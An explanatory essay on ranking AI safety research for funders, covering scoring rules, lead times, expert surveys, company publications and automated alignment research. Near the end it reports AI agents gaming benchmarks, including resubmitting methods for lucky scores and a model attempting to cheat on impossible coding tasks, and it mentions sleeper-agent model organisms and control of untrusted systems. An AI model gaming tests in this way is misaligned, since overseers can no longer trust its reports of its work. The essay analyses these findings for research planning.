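Some problems matter mainly because other work depends on them. Suppose area C removes no risk by itself, but solving it would raise A's chance of success from 5 to 20 per cent. If C has a 30 per cent chance, it is worth 10 × 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.45 points, slightly more than B. This assumes that somebody will then work on A, so a funder who pays for C may have to pay for A as well.

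Sometimes a solution is useless without another one. A safe AI system might need both a reliable way to set its goals and a reliable way to check them. If researchers have an 80 per cent chance of learning to set goals and a 20 per cent chance of learning to check them, raising the second chance by ten percentage points does four times as much good as raising the first by ten.

### What to start first

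A high score is a reason to do the work at some point, but it doesn't determine when. More money can't speed up some research, because each experiment depends on the result of the last one. Leaving spillover aside, suppose that A's chance falls from 5 to 1 per cent if it starts late, while B's stays at 20 per cent. Doing A first removes 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 points of risk in total, while doing B first removes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The order should depend on how much each area loses by waiting, which is 0.4 points for A and nothing for B.

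Now put A's spillover cost back, and assume it is the same whenever the work happens:

| Plan | Risk removed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.4 |
| A only | 0.1 |
| B first, then A | 0.1 |

A funder who can afford only one area should choose B. A funder who can afford both should start with A, despite its lower score. If it is too late to start A early, the funder should not fund it, because late work on A would cause more harm through spillover than it would prevent.

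### Two early attempts in AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined 29 research directions for their bearing on human extinction and noted possible harmful side effects of each. They kept directions that had such effects, because removing them all would have left "a very empty document". They declined to rank the directions, but grouped them by how many people and AI systems are involved. They expected progress in settings with fewer people and systems to help in settings with more, and progress in understanding systems to help in instructing and controlling them. These expected dependencies give some guidance on what to do first.

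Later in 2020 Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, gave ten areas marks out of ten, which he called entirely subjective. Six of them show the range:

| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect expected in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding AI and its developers accountable | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability (understanding how models reach their outputs) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
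| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of decision-making) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying helpfulness by neglect gives a crude version of the scoring rule. On the 2020 figures, interpretability scores 48, second to accountability at 56. On the 2030 figures, interpretability drops to 16, below agent foundations at 21, only because Critch expected so many people to have taken it up by then.

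Critch rated accountability and social choice highly because of his theory of how research helps. Governments rarely demand what looks technically impossible. Companies can plausibly say that nobody could comply with a demand if a method for meeting it is ten years away, but that is much harder to say once researchers have published one. He therefore thought that the most useful thing computer scientists could do for humanity's survival was to prepare for such demands.

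Critch rated robustness low because companies need it to sell products and so will fund it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in the comments on Critch's post. If a company launches a system as soon as it is 99 per cent reliable, research on reliability only brings the launch forward. But if the company weighs reliability against speed and other qualities, better research should also make the launched system more reliable. Critch answered that reliability dominates such decisions in practice. Neither offered measurements, and a study of how companies decide when to launch could be more useful than another round of ratings.

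They also disagreed about how much risk a solution would remove. Christiano saw a direct benefit in giving developers control over what their systems try to do. Critch expected the largest share of disasters to come from problems other than a single system with the wrong goals, such as competition among many systems that each serve their own users well. People can therefore rate the same research area in opposite ways even when they agree about the research itself.

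### Measuring capability spillover

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such judgements with data. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of ability into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score accounted for about 71 per cent of that variation. They then checked whether models that ranked high on capability also did so on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as honesty.

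Scores on many safety tests rose with models' general capability. The correlation was 82 per cent for a test of moral knowledge and 81 per cent for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. A company could therefore improve its safety scores just by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". However, three common tests of social bias correlated only weakly with capability, and more capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

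Results within one area could differ greatly depending on the test. Ren and colleagues looked at two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One had a 20 per cent correlation with accuracy and the other 96 per cent. They found such results hard to predict from verbal arguments about what counts as safety, and recommended reporting the correlation for every new safety benchmark.

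A correlation of this kind is closer to a measure of neglect than of spillover. It indicates that more capable models do better on a safety test, whereas spillover occurs when safety research makes models more capable. If a score rises whenever models improve, ordinary development will probably raise it without a safety funder's help. Sycophancy got worse with capability in these models, so somebody had to work on it deliberately.

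Ren and colleagues go too far in treating work on scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, as mostly repackaged capability research. They base this partly on GPQA, a set of hard science questions on which models' scores had a 78 per cent correlation with capability. But oversight researchers use such questions to test whether people can get the truth from a system that knows more than they do, which a model's own score doesn't measure.

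To measure spillover directly, researchers would have to apply a safety technique to some models and not others, then compare what the models can do. Even that would miss market effects. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. It began as a safety technique but also made chatbots much more useful, and comparing test scores would not capture the money and attention these chatbots attracted.

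### The 2025 expert survey

Most overviews of AI safety research describe the field without ranking its problems. The 2025 Singapore Consensus, for instance, sorts them into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. Researchers from rival companies and countries can probably agree more easily on an unranked list, but a funder with a limited budget still has to choose which problems to fund.

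O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to fill that gap in *Expert Survey*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They divided technical research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate those they knew well. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 did so. For each area, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements: that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing more than $10 billion, and that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gave each area a score out of 25.

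| Place | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Importance ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
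| 74 | Why oversized models still work on new data | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
| 75 | Which solutions training methods tend to favour | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| 76 | How training finds its way to a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

The exact rankings mean little, because only three people rated the top area, and it would have come sixth if one of them had given its importance a 3 instead of a 5. The broad pattern is better supported. Tests and monitoring did well, including in areas with many ratings and close agreement among the experts. The most popular area, detecting abilities that a model has but doesn't show, had 16 ratings and came sixth. The theory of why training works, which covers some of the questions Ali Rahimi had in mind when he compared machine learning to alchemy, came last. The experts apparently doubted that answering those questions would prevent many disasters.

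The survey's score differs from the scoring rule in two ways that affect the order. "Strongly agree" doesn't measure how much risk is at stake, so a problem worth 10 points of risk and one worth 2 could both get a 5 for importance. The two-year budget also counts against slow research, even when that research most needs an early start. Protecting AI systems against unauthorised access, for example, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th. O'Brien and colleagues list it separately as a long-term opportunity and recommend larger programmes for such security work. These programmes may have to begin before the quicker projects that outrank them, according to the lead-time calculation.

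The score also leaves out spillover. One respondent worried that predicting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would help developers build them and so cancel out the safety benefit. A large enough spillover could have moved the area far down the ranking, but nobody was asked to estimate its size.

The list leaves out another 29 areas because fewer than three people had rated them on one scale or the other. These include every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. The list therefore lacks the area that Critch had ranked joint highest for helpfulness. This omission results from who replied and is not evidence that experts thought the area unimportant.

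### What a developer puts off

Google DeepMind gave reasons for leaving some research areas out of its safety plan, though it did not score the areas. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and on misalignment, where a system knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. They set aside honest mistakes by AI systems because ordinary engineering practices such as testing should make severe ones very unlikely. In terms of the scoring rule, that leaves little risk for specialized research to remove.

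Google DeepMind also leaves out structural risks, which arise from the way many people, companies and AI systems interact. Reducing these risks often requires new norms or institutions, which a single developer is badly placed to supply. Google DeepMind's chance of success is therefore low, but a government or a university may have a better one. Critch worried most about much the same risks. If every developer leaves them to someone else, a funder outside the companies has a strong reason to consider these risks first.

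Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, using measures that developers could quickly add to today's training methods. They prefer these to approaches that might offer firmer theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. This is sensible for a company that may need protection soon. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody will start the research that takes ten years, and it will never be ready. They also postpone work on goal drift, in which a system's aims change over time, until it is less speculative. That creates a similar problem if the work turns out to be slow.

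### What the companies study

In 2024 Delaney and colleagues, at the same think tank that later ran the survey, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted each paper into one category. The categories don't match the survey's areas exactly, but a rough comparison is possible:

| Category | Share of company papers | Places of similar areas in the 2025 survey |
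|---|---|---|
| Making better use of human feedback | 39 per cent | Debate between AI systems 32nd, feedback from AI systems 69th |
| Interpretability | 24 per cent | Validating and applying methods 13th, analysing features and circuits 60th |
| Robustness | 13 per cent | Defence against misleading prompts 51st, small changes to inputs 65th |
| Safety evaluations | 11 per cent | 2nd, 3rd and 5th |
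| Safety of many AI systems together | None | 7th, 8th and 11th |
| Controlling AI systems that nobody trusts | None | 15th |

The companies published most in areas that the surveyed experts later considered less promising, and published nothing on interactions between AI systems, which the experts rated highly. This doesn't show that the companies chose badly, because the survey asked what *extra* money could achieve, and the experts may have rated some areas lower because companies already covered them well. The count also leaves out unpublished work, and some safety research is better left unpublished because people could use it to get around safeguards.

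Critch's forecasts look good by comparison. He expected preference learning and interpretability to be much less neglected by 2030, and by 2024 they were the companies' two largest research categories.

Delaney and colleagues explain the pattern partly by incentives. Companies gain from safety research that improves their reputation, helps them comply with regulations or makes their products more useful. Delaney's group thought these incentives were unlikely to do much for three areas: interactions between AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, and model organisms, which are deliberately faulty models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. Outside funders can do the most good by supporting promising research that companies have little reason to do.

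The mapping describes the field as it was, and at least one of the gaps it identified has since narrowed. By 2025 Shah and colleagues had made control of untrusted systems their second line of defence, to limit the damage if training fails to produce a model with the right goals. The gap on groups of AI systems shows less sign of narrowing. They put this topic largely outside their plan, along with other structural risks.

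### Work that a ranking excludes

A ranking by catastrophe undervalues research that prevents smaller harms. Software that wrongly refuses loans to thousands of people might never kill anyone or cost $10 billion, but those people still have a reason to want it fixed. A ranking limited to engineering methods similarly overlooks other ways to reduce risk. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out policy, governance and the study of how people use AI, so their list could not have shown whether new laws would reduce risk more than new monitoring software. Only 7 per cent of the respondents who described their background worked mainly in public policy.

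The usual reply is that a ranking serves one purpose at a time. Critch and Krueger write that leaving other social issues out of ARCHES is not a judgment of their importance. O'Brien and colleagues hope that later surveys will cover governance. This reply answers the charge of disrespect better than the worry about money, because a funder with one budget and one list will tend to pay for what is on the list. Keeping separate budgets for separate aims would address the worry about money better than combining everything into one score.

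The two kinds of research also overlap. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors, described promising problems for an academic audience. In a later post, Hendrycks explained how many of the same problems bear on human survival, which the paper had not discussed in full because many academics would not have been receptive. Critch gave fairness research 6 out of 10 for helpfulness because it shows that governments can successfully demand something of AI companies. A ranking based on catastrophic risk can include indirect benefits like this if someone explains how they would arise.

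But indirect benefits are easy to exaggerate. Daniel Filan pointed out in a comment on Critch's post that many demands for accountability are unjust or don't work, for instance when established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. A supporter of fairness or accountability research should be able to name the decision it would improve, just as a supporter of safety tests should be able to name the launch that a bad result would stop.

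Basic research is harder to justify by its value for safety. In 1975 nobody trying to make recombinant DNA safer would have paid for work on the structure of animal genes, yet two years later that work produced one of the better reasons to think that the danger was small. A funder can allow for such surprises by setting aside a fixed share of the budget, perhaps a tenth, for good basic research without asking what risk it removes. The size of the share is also a guess, but fixing it ensures that basic research gets some money however low it ranks.

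### What automated research changes

All these rankings assumed that people would do most of the work. AI systems can now do some of it, especially where a computer can check the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to try to correct ten faults in small language models, including sycophancy and deception. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. The score was zero unless the model improved on every benchmark, so an agent couldn't succeed by training for just one.

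For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers had also proposed methods, after up to eight hours' work each. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy ones. Surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

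In a further trial, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. But Sonnet had been trying to raise the score on that same audit, which covered only the ten faults, so the trial provides little evidence about faults that nobody has listed.

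If these results hold up, they lower the value of human work on problems with good benchmarks. If B is such a problem and agents will probably solve it anyway, an extra human team might add only 2 percentage points to the chance of a solution instead of 20. B's score would then fall from 0.4 to 0.04, below A's 0.1, and people's time would be better spent on A. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so a funder has little reason to hire people for what the agents do well.

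Building a good benchmark becomes more valuable for the same reason. Like area C, it removes no risk by itself, but it can let hundreds of agents work on a problem that only people could work on before. Several varied benchmarks are better than one, since methods the agents developed against a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict faults that have not yet appeared, so that researchers can write tests for them in time.

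Their capability check would not prevent safety research from also improving capabilities. It rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but it would have passed one that made the model better at them. Anyone who wants automated safety research to leave capabilities unchanged would have to check for gains as well as losses.

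### Problems without an answer key

Chen and colleagues chose faults that are easy to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that much of alignment research instead involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding what a test reveals about a system that is too dangerous to try out under real conditions, and combining many pieces of evidence into one verdict.

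Combining evidence is difficult because the pieces may share a mistake, a problem Kent saw in the safety arguments for the RHIC collider. Three studies that each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong would all be wrong only one time in a thousand if their errors were independent. But if they share an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all three would be wrong if it were, the chance that all three are wrong is at least one in 20. Agents built from the same model, with the same training, are especially likely to share mistakes. They may also produce far more studies than people can read, so a false conclusion could appear to have a great deal of support.

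Training may make the remaining errors harder to find. If developers reward agents for work that human reviewers approve of, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers miss. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a better score by chance. Bowkis and colleagues cite worse figures for harder work, including that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Those cases were fairly easy to detect because the tasks were known to have no honest solution.

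Alignment researchers can correct a wrong verdict on a weak system, but they may get no second attempt after a wrong verdict on a dangerous one. Capability research has quicker and safer feedback, since a developer can train a model, test it and adjust the method. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that automated alignment research will keep improving but more slowly than capability research. Their own agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. Researchers could make far fewer attempts at fixing a fault that appears only after an agent has worked for several days.

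This strengthens the case for starting slow, uncheckable work early. Suppose a problem needs eight years of research that agents can't speed up, and dangerous systems are ten years away, which leaves two years to spare. If automation brings those systems forward to six years from now, the research will finish two years late even if it starts today, and a funder would have to look for a partial solution or a way to delay the systems. Automation can also help with slow problems by taking over programming and routine experiments, and how much time this saves is one of the most useful things a funder could find out.

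Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make agents reliable at work that people can't easily check. Developers could train them on tasks with known answers and hope the good habits carry over, or they could break a hard judgement into smaller parts that people can check. Both problems are unsolved, and a great deal of other research now depends on them. The 2025 survey ranked debate between AI systems, a version of the second approach, 32nd. It ranked eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows, 39th, mainly because experts doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Those rankings look too low if agents are about to take over much of the testing work that ranked above them.

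Bowkis and colleagues consider deciding which research to fund one of the tasks that are hard to supervise. An AI system could fill in every number in the scoring rule within minutes, and its ranking might well look more thorough than one from 53 experts. But a funder would have no quick way to check the ranking, and might discover a neglected problem only when it was too late to start work on it.
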